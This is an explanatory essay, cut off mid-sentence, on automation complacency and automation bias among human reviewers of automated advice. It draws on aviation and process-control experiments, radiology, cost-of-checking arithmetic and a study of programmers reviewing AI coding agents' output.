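# Automation complacency in human oversight of AI recommendations, and why confidence scores make decisions look objective

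## What a human reviewer of automated recommendations is meant to do

Hospitals, employers and air traffic services use software that proposes decisions, and they often assign a person to check each proposal for mistakes before it takes effect. Automation complacency occurs when that person checks the system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, and so misses mistakes. Researchers first studied the problem in cockpits and control rooms, and more recently in work with artificial intelligence (AI). A related problem is that attaching a probability to the software's advice can make a debatable judgement look like a measurement.

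Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a radiology case in which a patient has a CT scan of the head for a suspected acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding inside the skull). Software highlights the suspect regions of the scan and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist reviews the marks and the images, makes the diagnosis, and overrides the software if it is wrong. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention.

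The radiologist here is the reviewer, the person who receives an automated recommendation and can accept, change or reject it. The software is a decision aid, a system that alerts a person to something or recommends what to conclude or do. The radiologist uses the software to get through the day's scans and, as reviewer, is also supposed to catch its mistakes. A senior radiologist might also audit past diagnoses, and a hospital safety officer might look for a slow decline in accuracy over many patients. They can get the software changed or withdrawn, but usually too late to help a patient whose scan it has already misread.

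An alert, such as the highlighted region, draws attention to something and leaves the reviewer to work out what it is. A recommendation, such as a draft report with the diagnosis already filled in, states what to conclude or do. A wrong recommendation gives the reviewer something to examine, but a missing alert doesn't, since an unmarked scan looks the same whether the patient is healthy or the software overlooked a bleed. Researchers call it a commission error when a reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, and an omission error when a reviewer fails to act because the aid gave no alert.

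### The four outcomes

Advice from an automated system is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. This treats the absence of an alert as advice that there is no problem.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Error caught |

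Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of automation "disuse". When a question has more than two possible answers, rejecting incorrect advice doesn't guarantee a good decision, because a reviewer can replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

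A reviewer's rate of agreement with the aid is weak evidence of which of these outcomes is occurring. Suppose the aid answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 right. One reviewer accepts the 95 right answers and rejects the 5 wrong ones, and ends with no errors. Another accepts 90 of the right answers and all 5 wrong ones, and rejects the other 5 right answers. The second reviewer ends with 10 errors, twice as many as the aid would have made alone. Both reviewers accepted 95 percent of the answers, so telling them apart requires knowing which answers were correct.

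Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of what an organisation may want from its reviewer. The least demanding is handover, in which the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves sound ones alone, so that the pair may do better than either would separately. A reviewer who rejects a lot of advice might do well at error detection and still make the overall result worse, as the second reviewer above did without catching any errors.

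### What a reviewer needs in order to add anything

The reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the automated aid. A radiologist has the images, and may also have the patient's symptoms and earlier scans. An official who sees only a risk score and a name has nothing to check the score against, and can only agree with it or guess. Evidence is also of little use to a reviewer who lacks the skill to read it. Gaube and colleagues divide this skill into noticing the relevant cue and interpreting it correctly. A radiologist can miss a faint bleed, or see it and mistake it for a scanner artefact.

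Reviewers also need time to read, and an employer can leave them too little without telling them to stop checking. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance do this, as does a heavy caseload if overriding the aid requires a written justification while agreeing takes one click.

A reviewer's authority depends partly on formal permission to change or stop the output. It also depends on whether the reviewer is willing to use that permission and whether any useful intervention is available at that moment. A reviewer who can object but cannot alter the outcome has responsibility without control. Gaube and colleagues consider this the most serious failure of oversight because the organisation appears to have a human in charge. The discussion of what counts as meaningful human review covers which of these powers the law requires.

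A reviewer can have all of this and still add nothing if they make the same errors as the aid. Suppose the aid is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases. A reviewer who catches 4 of those errors and leaves the right advice alone reduces the errors to 1. A reviewer who misreads the same 5 cases will agree with the aid every time, so all 5 errors remain. Tested without the aid, that reviewer would still score 95 percent. General competence is therefore weak evidence that a person will catch a particular system's errors.

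Suppose an aid is wrong in 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, and the reviewer, working alone, is also wrong in 500. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 25 cases, which is 5 percent of 500. They will disagree in about 950, with the aid wrong in half of those and the reviewer wrong in the other half. If the reviewer's answer always wins, 500 errors remain, the same number as without the aid. Using both reduces errors only if someone treats a disagreement as a reason to look again. If the second look settled every disagreement correctly, about 25 errors would remain. If the reviewer's errors coincide completely with the aid's, there are no disagreements to look into, and all 500 errors remain.

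Real cases presumably lie between these extremes. A blurred scan is hard for both software and people to read. A reviewer who sees the aid's mark before looking at the images may also make a mistake they would not have made alone, in which case the aid caused the overlap in errors.

### Complacency, automation bias and deskilling

Three terms describe how a reviewer can fall short of this role. Automation complacency is checking less than the system's error rate and the stakes call for. Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on an aid.

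In the radiology case, a complacent reader glances at an unmarked scan and moves on. A reader with automation bias may spend longer but accepts the software's diagnosis without weighing it against the images. A deskilled reader may study the images closely but no longer be able to tell whether the software is right. More time would help the complacent reader and perhaps the one with automation bias, but it would do little for the deskilled reader.

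The boundary between complacency and automation bias is less clear in the literature than the definitions suggest. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish them by the kind of failure, linking automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) instead attributes both omission and commission errors to automation bias, and treats complacency and bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. On that view, the same lapse of attention can appear as either, depending on what the aid did.

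### Where the concern began

NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976 so that pilots, controllers and others could report hazards confidentially. The system received 1,464 reports in its first three months. In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) identified automation, in the air and on the ground, as a source of human problems whose seriousness might not yet be fully understood. In one of their examples, radar data processing at the Miami control centre failed for five minutes. The indicator that should have alerted controllers to their frozen display also failed, so the screens still looked normal.

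In a contrasting report from the same months, an airline pilot landing at San Francisco had flaps that would not extend fully and deliberately steepened the descent. The ground proximity warning to pull up was so loud that the crew could not hear each other or the tower. The pilot landed anyway and later wrote that a few malfunctions are enough to give a pilot real doubts about such a system. The first quarter's reports therefore already included one case in which people could not know that the automation had failed, and another in which someone had learned from experience to discount its warnings.

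The word complacency does not appear in that first report, but the reporting system later defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Gawron, 2019, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*). Accident investigators also used the term. The International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* list a contribution titled "Complacency - It Kills".

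"Complacency" is an imprecise explanation for an accident. The NASA definition combines a mood, a lapse in watching and a judgment that the lapse was unjustified. That judgment requires a standard for how much watching would have been enough. A crash doesn't establish that standard, because a crew that checks at a sensible rate can still miss a rare fault. An older definition quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency* attributes the condition to experience, training and knowledge, which would make nearly every professional crew suspect. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, reports the criticism that the term substitutes one big word for another and gives only the illusion of an explanation.

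In 1980, Earl Wiener and Curry identified the monitoring of complex systems as a problem of flight-deck automation. The following year, Wiener gave a paper titled "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" He called for experiments, which could compare how much people checked with how much the situation required. Incident reports don't show this, and they contain many reasons for lapses other than complacency. Gawron describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the leading problem. The most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task, which Jones and Endsley counted separately from over-reliance on automation.

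*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) shifted the argument from the operator's attitude to the job that designers had created. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the rest. In practice, operators monitor the automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. But an experienced operator needs regular practice to bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions. Without practice the skill decays, and a former expert who takes over may overshoot the target and make the process oscillate. Operators also take over when something is already wrong with the process, so they need more than their usual skill after lack of practice has reduced it.

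Watching is no easier. Bainbridge argues from vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when it stops working. The classic remedy is to make operators keep a log, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In one study she cites, operators with computer aid even did worse than those without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

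In her hardest objection, Bainbridge asks how a person can decide that the computer is wrong if the organisation installed it because human judgement was not good enough for the task. She concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". I think that is too strong as a general claim. The arithmetic above suggests that a less accurate person can still help if their errors fall on different cases and somebody looks into the disagreements. Her conclusion holds better for the plants she had in mind, where the computer may act faster than anyone can follow and there is no time for a second look.

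Bainbridge reports no new experiment, and her argument only partly fits decision aids, because a radiologist who reads every scan keeps practising. It fits much better if a hospital lets software clear the apparently normal scans on its own, because people would then read only the doubtful ones and would see fewer of the ordinary scans against which a doubtful one looks odd. Bainbridge similarly feared that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and whose successors would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

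## Automation complacency: checking less as a system proves reliable

Wiener had asked for experiments, and complacency has three parts they can measure: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less than some standard requires, and misses failures as a result. A radiologist who studies every image and still overlooks a faint bleed doesn't meet the definition, because the checking was adequate. A radiologist who skips the images of a scan the system left unmarked doesn't meet it either if the scan turns out to be healthy, because no failure was missed, though doing the same with another patient could miss one.

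In a simulator, researchers decide when the automation fails, so they can easily count the failures people miss. It is harder to determine how much checking would have been enough, and the early experiments mostly compared how many failures people caught under different conditions.

### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants manually performed a tracking task and managed the fuel supply while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. They also had to spot the malfunctions it missed.

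The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. Participants with constant reliability caught 33 percent of the automation's failures, and those with variable reliability caught 82 percent. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants caught nearly every failure regardless of whether reliability was constant or variable.

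The design compared a system whose reliability stayed constant with one whose reliability kept changing. Some people in the constant group had a system that was constantly poor, so the design supports a narrower claim than "people relax when a machine is reliable". A person whose system doesn't change may form an opinion of it in the first 20 minutes and stop revising it, while a system that gets worse every so often keeps giving people a reason to look. The second experiment also rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the failures were too hard to see.

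Thackray and Touchstone's earlier study, *Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task with and without Computer Aiding* (1989), looked for complacency and found no clear sign of it. Participants watched a simulated air traffic display, and those with a computer aid coped about as well when it failed as those without one. Watching the display was their only task, which probably explains the result, since participants in the 1993 study did well when they had nothing else to attend to. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise concludes, from a wider set of experiments, that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

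A system's reliability may affect how much people check it less than one would expect. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 percent. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention roughly equally rather than looking most at the least reliable display, and they detected failures about as well on one display as on another. Perhaps they never learned which displays were more reliable, or judged the whole panel together. They did worse when the workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which fits the earlier point that a missing alert gives the reviewer nothing to examine. The experiment supports the idea that competing work reduces checking, but gives little support to the idea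 that a better record reduces it further.

### Rare failures and experienced operators

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested a 30-minute session in which the automation failed only once, which is closer to how most equipment in service behaves than a routine that misses one malfunction after another in that time. One group did tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring together, another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task, waiting for a rare signal on a plain display. People doing all three flight tasks were worse at noticing the automation's one failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines manually.

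Molloy and Parasuraman also found that more people caught the failure in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10, both in the group with three tasks and in the group with the plain display. The people who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching may not extend to busier displays. A radiologist with one complicated scan and nothing else to do is probably like the people who only watched the engines, while one with a long worklist and a ringing phone is closer to the group with three tasks.

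*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of a proposed system in which controllers and pilots would share decisions. A decision aid warned the controllers when two aircraft were heading into conflict. When the aid failed to warn them, they were less likely to notice the conflict than when they worked without the aid. Eye tracking showed that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less. Experiments with pilots have given similar results.

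Putting the automated display where people were already looking did not stop them from missing failures. In *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation*, Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997) laid the engine display over the tracking display, so that anyone doing the tracking had the engine readings in front of them. A person can evidently have an instrument in view while thinking about something else, so eye tracking may overstate how much people check.

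This pattern can be explained without the self-satisfaction that the older aviation definition mentioned. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of an operator, built as a network of simple connected units. The model reproduces the basic loss of monitoring, the effects of variable reliability and task complexity, and the recovery that follows when the automation hands control back to the operator from time to time. However, a model can fit these results without working the way people do.

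### Whether little checking is a mistake

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that missed failures cannot show complacency unless researchers know how often a sensible person would have checked. Someone watching several instruments must leave each one unwatched most of the time. How often to check an instrument depends on how quickly it can go wrong and how serious that would be. A reliable system needs few checks, so even the best schedule will miss some faults, and a system that never fails needs no checks. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, Moray and Inagaki add that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be the fault of poor design.

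Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to calculate the missing standard for judging complacency, which is the best way to divide attention. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a multi-task flight simulation, found the one with the lowest penalty, and compared it with what people had done in an earlier experiment. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

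Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence that something other than complacency caused the poor monitoring. The finding would fit people who begin badly and slowly learn where to look, but it is harder to reconcile with the 1993 experiment, where the gap opened only after about 20 minutes. However, the 1993 result concerns how many failures people caught, while this one concerns how efficiently they looked.

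Dekker objects more broadly that complacency is a folk concept, a familiar label that doesn't break a failure down into anything measurable. This objection applies less to experiments than to accident reports, because a researcher can say beforehand what result would count against complacency, and Thackray and Touchstone obtained such a result. But a researcher who measures only missed failures leaves out the middle part of the definition, and Dekker's objection is the same as Moray and Inagaki's on that point.

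In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) directly measured how much people checked an automated aid's diagnoses. In their experiment, 24 people ran a process control simulation with a decision aid that diagnosed faults and advised how to manage them. The researchers compared the information participants looked up before acting on a diagnosis with the information needed to verify it, and found that participants looked up too little. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, the participants who followed it (a commission error) tended to be those who had checked least.

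To test a remedy, this experiment also exposed some participants to rare failures of the aid during training. They later checked more than the others, but still not always enough. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied the effects of such training in a related experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some of their 24 participants experienced missed alarms in training, and the rest were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms checked more for them and made fewer omission errors, but they were no more careful about the aid's diagnoses and followed wrong ones as often as the others did.

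People therefore seem to learn about the particular kind of failure they have experienced. If the same holds in medicine, radiologists who train on scans where the software missed a bleed would search unmarked scans more carefully, but would trust the software's diagnoses as much as before. But Bahner and colleagues divided only 24 people between two groups, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement in how participants checked the diagnoses.

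Bahner, Hüper and Manzey partly answered Moray and Inagaki's objection by measuring checking against a standard set independently of whether anyone missed a failure. But that standard is complete verification, and a reviewer who looks up most of the relevant readings when using a very reliable aid may be using their time well. Researchers can't say the reviewer should have checked more without also knowing how often the aid is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

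### What a check is worth

A simple model puts these quantities together. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of a check. A check saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average, so it pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check catches 80 percent of errors, an uncaught error costs 500, and a check costs 5, all in the same unit of money. If 2 percent of outputs are wrong, a check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 on average, more than it costs. Suppose the developer then improves the system until only 0.5 percent of outputs are wrong. A check now saves only 2 on average and still costs 5, so it is cheaper to stop checking. The table compares the two policies over 1,000 cases.

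| | 2% of outputs wrong, all checked | 0.5% of outputs wrong, none checked |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong outputs** | 20 | 5 |
| **Errors caught** | 16 | 0 |
| **Errors that get through** | 4 | 5 |
| **Cost of checking** | 5,000 | 0 |
| **Loss from errors** | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| **Total cost** | 7,000 | 2,500 |

The total cost falls by almost two thirds, although one more error gets through. Moray and Inagaki are right in this example. The reviewer who stops checking misses every failure of the improved system but isn't complacent, because the error rate and the stakes no longer justify checking.

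However, the people who bear the loss may not receive the saving. If the 5,000 is staff time and the losses fall on patients or benefit claimants, the organisation saves 5,000 and those people lose another 500. They are worse off because the organisation stopped checking when the system became four times as accurate. If it had kept checking, only one error in 1,000 cases would have got through, and they would have been much better off.

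Checking too little can also make sense for a reviewer who bears all the effort of checking but only part of the loss from errors. Suppose the reviewer feels a tenth of the loss, perhaps as blame. At the original error rate of 2 percent, a check is then worth 0.8 to the reviewer but takes effort worth 5. A reviewer who follows that incentive checks nothing, and 20 errors get through instead of 4. This is complacency in the full sense, because the error rate and the stakes did warrant checking. It is also a reasonable response to the job as the employer arranged it, and telling the reviewer to be more vigilant would not change the incentive.

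When a missed error does more harm, checking is worthwhile at a lower error rate. With a loss of 500, it is worthwhile until fewer than 1 output in 80 is wrong. With a loss of 5,000, which may be more realistic for a missed haemorrhage, it is worthwhile until fewer than 1 in 800 is wrong. Workload raises the threshold, because a person with three tasks has to neglect two of them to check the third. Some reduction in checking was therefore justified under the conditions that produced complacency in 1993. Workload can't explain the whole result, because participants whose automation varied in reliability had the same three tasks and caught far more failures. Their tracking or fuel management may have been worse as a result.

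Another assumption of the model is that the reviewer knows the error rate, but reviewers generally have to estimate it from experience. At an error rate of 2 percent, where checking is worthwhile in the example, a reviewer has about a 45 percent chance of making 50 checks without finding an error. That feels like a good record, but it is weak evidence that checking can stop. A reviewer would need about 300 checks without finding an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below the threshold of 1 in 80. A reviewer who stops checking altogether also stops learning about the error rate, so if a software update raises it back to 2 percent, the reviewer won't find out from experience until the losses appear.

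### Supervising a coding agent

Programmers now face the same decision with coding agents, AI systems that write and change software on their own when given a task. Interviews suggest that at least some programmers check less as the agent succeeds. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one regular user said in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Another recalled being shocked into verifying things again after discovering that an AI system had cited an article that did not exist.

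The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each participant completed two rounds of three short tasks, with an agent that wrote the code and automatic tests that the code had to pass. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with an error that made the tests fail, and one with a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the tests. The silent defects were seeded errors, which the researchers had planted to measure how often people caught them. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was correct.

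Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39 percent. They handed over the other 43 pieces of faulty code as finished. After each task they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement, and in 34 of those 43 cases the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time spent on the task was a much better indicator of whether they had fixed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the difference must be time spent on the repair.

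Whether this was complacency depends on the stakes. Half of the solutions that passed the tests at the outset were wrong, a far higher error rate than in the worked example. If five extra minutes of checking caught half of the defects, it would save time overall whenever a defect would later take more than 20 minutes to fix, which is a short time in real software. But mistakes in the laboratory had little consequence for the participants, and one of them said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. Low stakes would be a good reason to check less if people had knowingly accepted a risk, but their confidence ratings suggest that most of them believed there was no defect to find.

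After seeing the results for their first three solutions, participants fixed 51 percent of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28 percent in the first. In each round, about 92 percent made some check beyond the compulsory tests, so the gain came from better checks and better reading of the results. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found a similar benefit from encountering failures in training. The gain is also what one would expect if participants had realised that the experiment contained traps, as one said outright.

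The evidence that success reduced checking is weaker. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct solution came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust, but the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Across all the task orders, participants caught about 39 percent of silent defects before the visible failure and 40 percent after it. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing 75 percent of them in one task and 8 percent in another.

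Many of the misses were due to too little checking. In 6 of the 43, participants relied on the compulsory tests alone. In another 23, they made generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. Such checks were seldom enough to find the error. In one task, for example, the code had to total a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Only a test that included a refund could expose this, such as checking that a charge and an equal refund left a balance of zero.

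The other 14 misses came from people who had examined a specific risk. In 5 cases they tested for the wrong problem, and in 4 they found the defect but failed to repair it. Skill probably matters here, since the advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and the beginners 17 percent. People with more experience of using AI agents did no better than the rest. In the remaining 5 cases, participants ran a test that showed the defect on screen but still handed the code over.

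## Automation bias: following advice that the evidence contradicts

The five programmers who handed over code after a test had shown them the defect followed the agent despite a result that contradicted it. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of pilots used to computerised cockpits, traces such errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, here something like "do what the computer says". Because the computer is usually right, the habit only becomes visible when the computer fails.

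A spellchecker can lead a writer to make both omission and commission errors. The writer makes an omission error when they type "form" instead of "from", the spellchecker doesn't underline it because "form" is a real word, and they send the letter without rereading it. They make a commission error when the spellchecker underlines a client's surname and suggests an ordinary word, and they accept the change even though a letter from the client, with the surname at the bottom, is on the desk.

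### The cockpit experiments

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, put pilots in a flight simulator with an engine emergency. The pilots had to decide which of two engines to shut down. The checklist pointed to the wrong one, while the engine gauges suggested that the other was in worse condition. Of the pilots with an electronic checklist, 75 percent followed the error, compared with 25 percent of those with a paper one. Since the confusing emergency led a quarter of the paper-checklist group to the wrong engine, the electronic checklist can account for only part of the 75 percent. The sample was also small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

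The 1998 study gave pilots several chances to make an omission error and one to make a commission error. They missed up to 55 percent of the events the automation failed to report. When a false message warned of an engine fire, every pilot shut the engine down. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) notes that five other fire indicators were available, and that shutting down on the message alone broke the pilots' own stated rule. Afterwards, 67 percent of the pilots remembered seeing confirming evidence that had not been there.

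If everyone in a simulation has the automation, the results can't show what the same people would have missed without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick addressed this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), and Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In the study, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point.

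Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event 6 times and gave a wrong instruction 6 times. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65 percent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

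The aid still improved the overall score. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| Type of event | Number | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| **Aid silent** | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| **Aid wrong** | 6 | about 6 | 2.1 |
| **All events** | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

(Skitka gives no separate figure for how the unaided students did on the six events where the aid was wrong. The other figures imply that they got nearly all of them right.)

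The aid alone was right on 88 events, and the students who used it were right on 88.7. Although their gauges never failed, the students gave less than one more correct response in a hundred than if they had obeyed every instruction and otherwise done nothing. In the terms used earlier, the pair did better than the person alone but achieved almost no synergy.

The students gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it failed. The aid did more harm than good if each error it caused was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as each error it prevented. The experiment counted all errors equally, but in a cockpit a missed engine failure would matter more than a missed radio call.

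In Sarter and Schroeder's *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), 27 pilots flew simulator approaches during which ice built up on the aircraft, some with a decision aid and some without. Wing ice and tail ice call for different responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse. Pilots stalled in 30 percent of encounters without the aid, 18 percent when its advice was correct, and 89 percent when its advice was wrong.

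On these figures, correct advice prevented 12 stalls per 100 encounters and wrong advice caused 59. The aid would therefore have to be right roughly 83 percent of the time just to leave the number of stalls unchanged. This calculation rests on a small group of pilots and assumes that pilots would react the same way to an aid with a different accuracy, which is doubtful. But it shows how an aid that is right most of the time can still cause more stalls than it prevents.

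### Three proposed causes

One explanation is that people save effort. Reading an instruction takes less work than finding the relevant gauge and interpreting it. Process control experiments by Bahner and colleagues fit this explanation, because the people who followed a false diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes Wickens and Dixon's view that operators may knowingly depend on an unreliable aid to keep their attention for other tasks.

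If saving effort were the whole explanation, students with the aid should have had more attention for keeping the symbol on the target. In Skitka's experiment, they did no better at this than students without the aid, found the session just as difficult, and reported trying just as hard. Reading the aid's messages may have used up the effort it saved, or the students may have saved effort but not used it elsewhere. Either way, the experiment gives the effort explanation little direct support.

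A second explanation is that people credit the machine with superior ability. Students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate also made more errors of both kinds. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.59 for commissions, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Yet the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 percent on average when it was 94 percent, and all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. The aid also did make responses more accurate for the group as a whole.

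Skitka concludes in her discussion that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and she calls the picture somewhat contradictory. But her table labels the measure as the estimated share of events on which the aid failed, and its correlations with errors are negative. If the label is right, students who expected more failures made fewer errors, as the second explanation would predict.

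The third explanation is shared responsibility. People often try less hard in groups than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching for brief flashes on a screen. Someone with a decision aid may treat it as a colleague who is already keeping watch. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66, the strongest in Skitka's data) and more omission errors (0.44).

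However, the students filled in the questionnaire at the end of the session. Students who had followed the aid for an hour could hardly deny handing over some responsibility, so the answers may describe the behaviour without explaining it. The correlations also come from only 39 people. If an aid reduces effort the way a human partner does, a second crew member should have had some effect too, but in Skitka's next experiment pairs made about as many errors as individuals.

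Skitka also tested whether people follow wrong automated instructions because they prefer acting to waiting. Automated instructions nearly always tell people to do something, while a normal gauge reading implies doing nothing, so people with this preference would follow wrong instructions even if they had no special regard for the aid. She gave 61 students a written scenario in which a nuclear plant's computer and gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. The students tended to side with whichever source called for a shutdown. This tendency was about as strong when that source was the gauges as when it was the computer, and it was stronger when failing to act might release radioactivity.

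A scenario about a car gave a similar result. Students tended to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood when told of engine trouble, even if the report came from the less reliable source. This preference disappeared in a dangerous neighbourhood, so at least some commission errors may reflect a belief that acting unnecessarily is safer than wrongly failing to act. That belief can't explain omission errors, in which people fail to act.

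### Three routes to the same error

A person who follows wrong advice may never have looked at the evidence against it, may have looked and decided that the aid was more likely to be right, or may have looked without taking in what they saw. The researcher records the same button press in all three cases.

Skitka used the scenarios to separate the first two routes. If people see contrary evidence but give it too little weight, they should still favour the computer when shown both readings. In one scenario, 70 students imagined a pilot whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. Skitka told them whether each source was 50, 80 or 90 percent reliable and asked which engine they would shut down. On average, they favoured neither source. They generally chose the more reliable one, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable.

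She concluded that commission errors in the simulator came from not checking. This is plausible, but the simulator task was more demanding than the scenarios. Students reading a scenario saw the contrary evidence and the reliability of both sources in one sentence and had nothing else to do, whereas people in the simulator had to find the evidence and remember how much to trust it while operating a joystick. The average also hid differences between students. In the aircraft scenario, some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, so a minority may discount contrary evidence even when the group appears unbiased.

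In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch had participants supervise a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants had to open the relevant readings to verify a diagnosis, which left a record of each check. About 43 percent followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and half of those had opened all the data they needed to see that it was wrong.

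Not checking cannot be the explanation for that half. Manzey and colleagues propose that some of them actively discounted the contradictory readings. They suggest that others opened the readings but processed them too inattentively to notice the conflict. The two are hard to tell apart from a record of clicks, but people who discounted a reading should be able to report it afterwards and say why it didn't count, whereas inattentive readers would not know that there had been a conflict.

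The pilots who remembered confirming evidence of a fire are an extreme case of the second kind of failure, if their memories were sincere. They seem to have filled in the signs they expected from a fire. They may instead have shut the engine down first and reconstructed their reasons when someone asked, and their later memories can't show which came first.

An organisation can easily verify that a reviewer opened a file, but half of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis in the plant simulation would have passed such an audit. They would also have scored perfectly on the previous section's measure of complacency, because comparing the information people looked up with the information they needed detects only the first route.

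### When following wrong advice is a reasonable bet

A commission error shows that the advice was wrong, and that somebody followed it. It doesn't show that following it was a mistake given what the person could know. Suppose that an aid is right in 95 percent of yes-or-no cases and that a reviewer's own reading of the evidence is right in 85 percent, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the chance that the aid is right is

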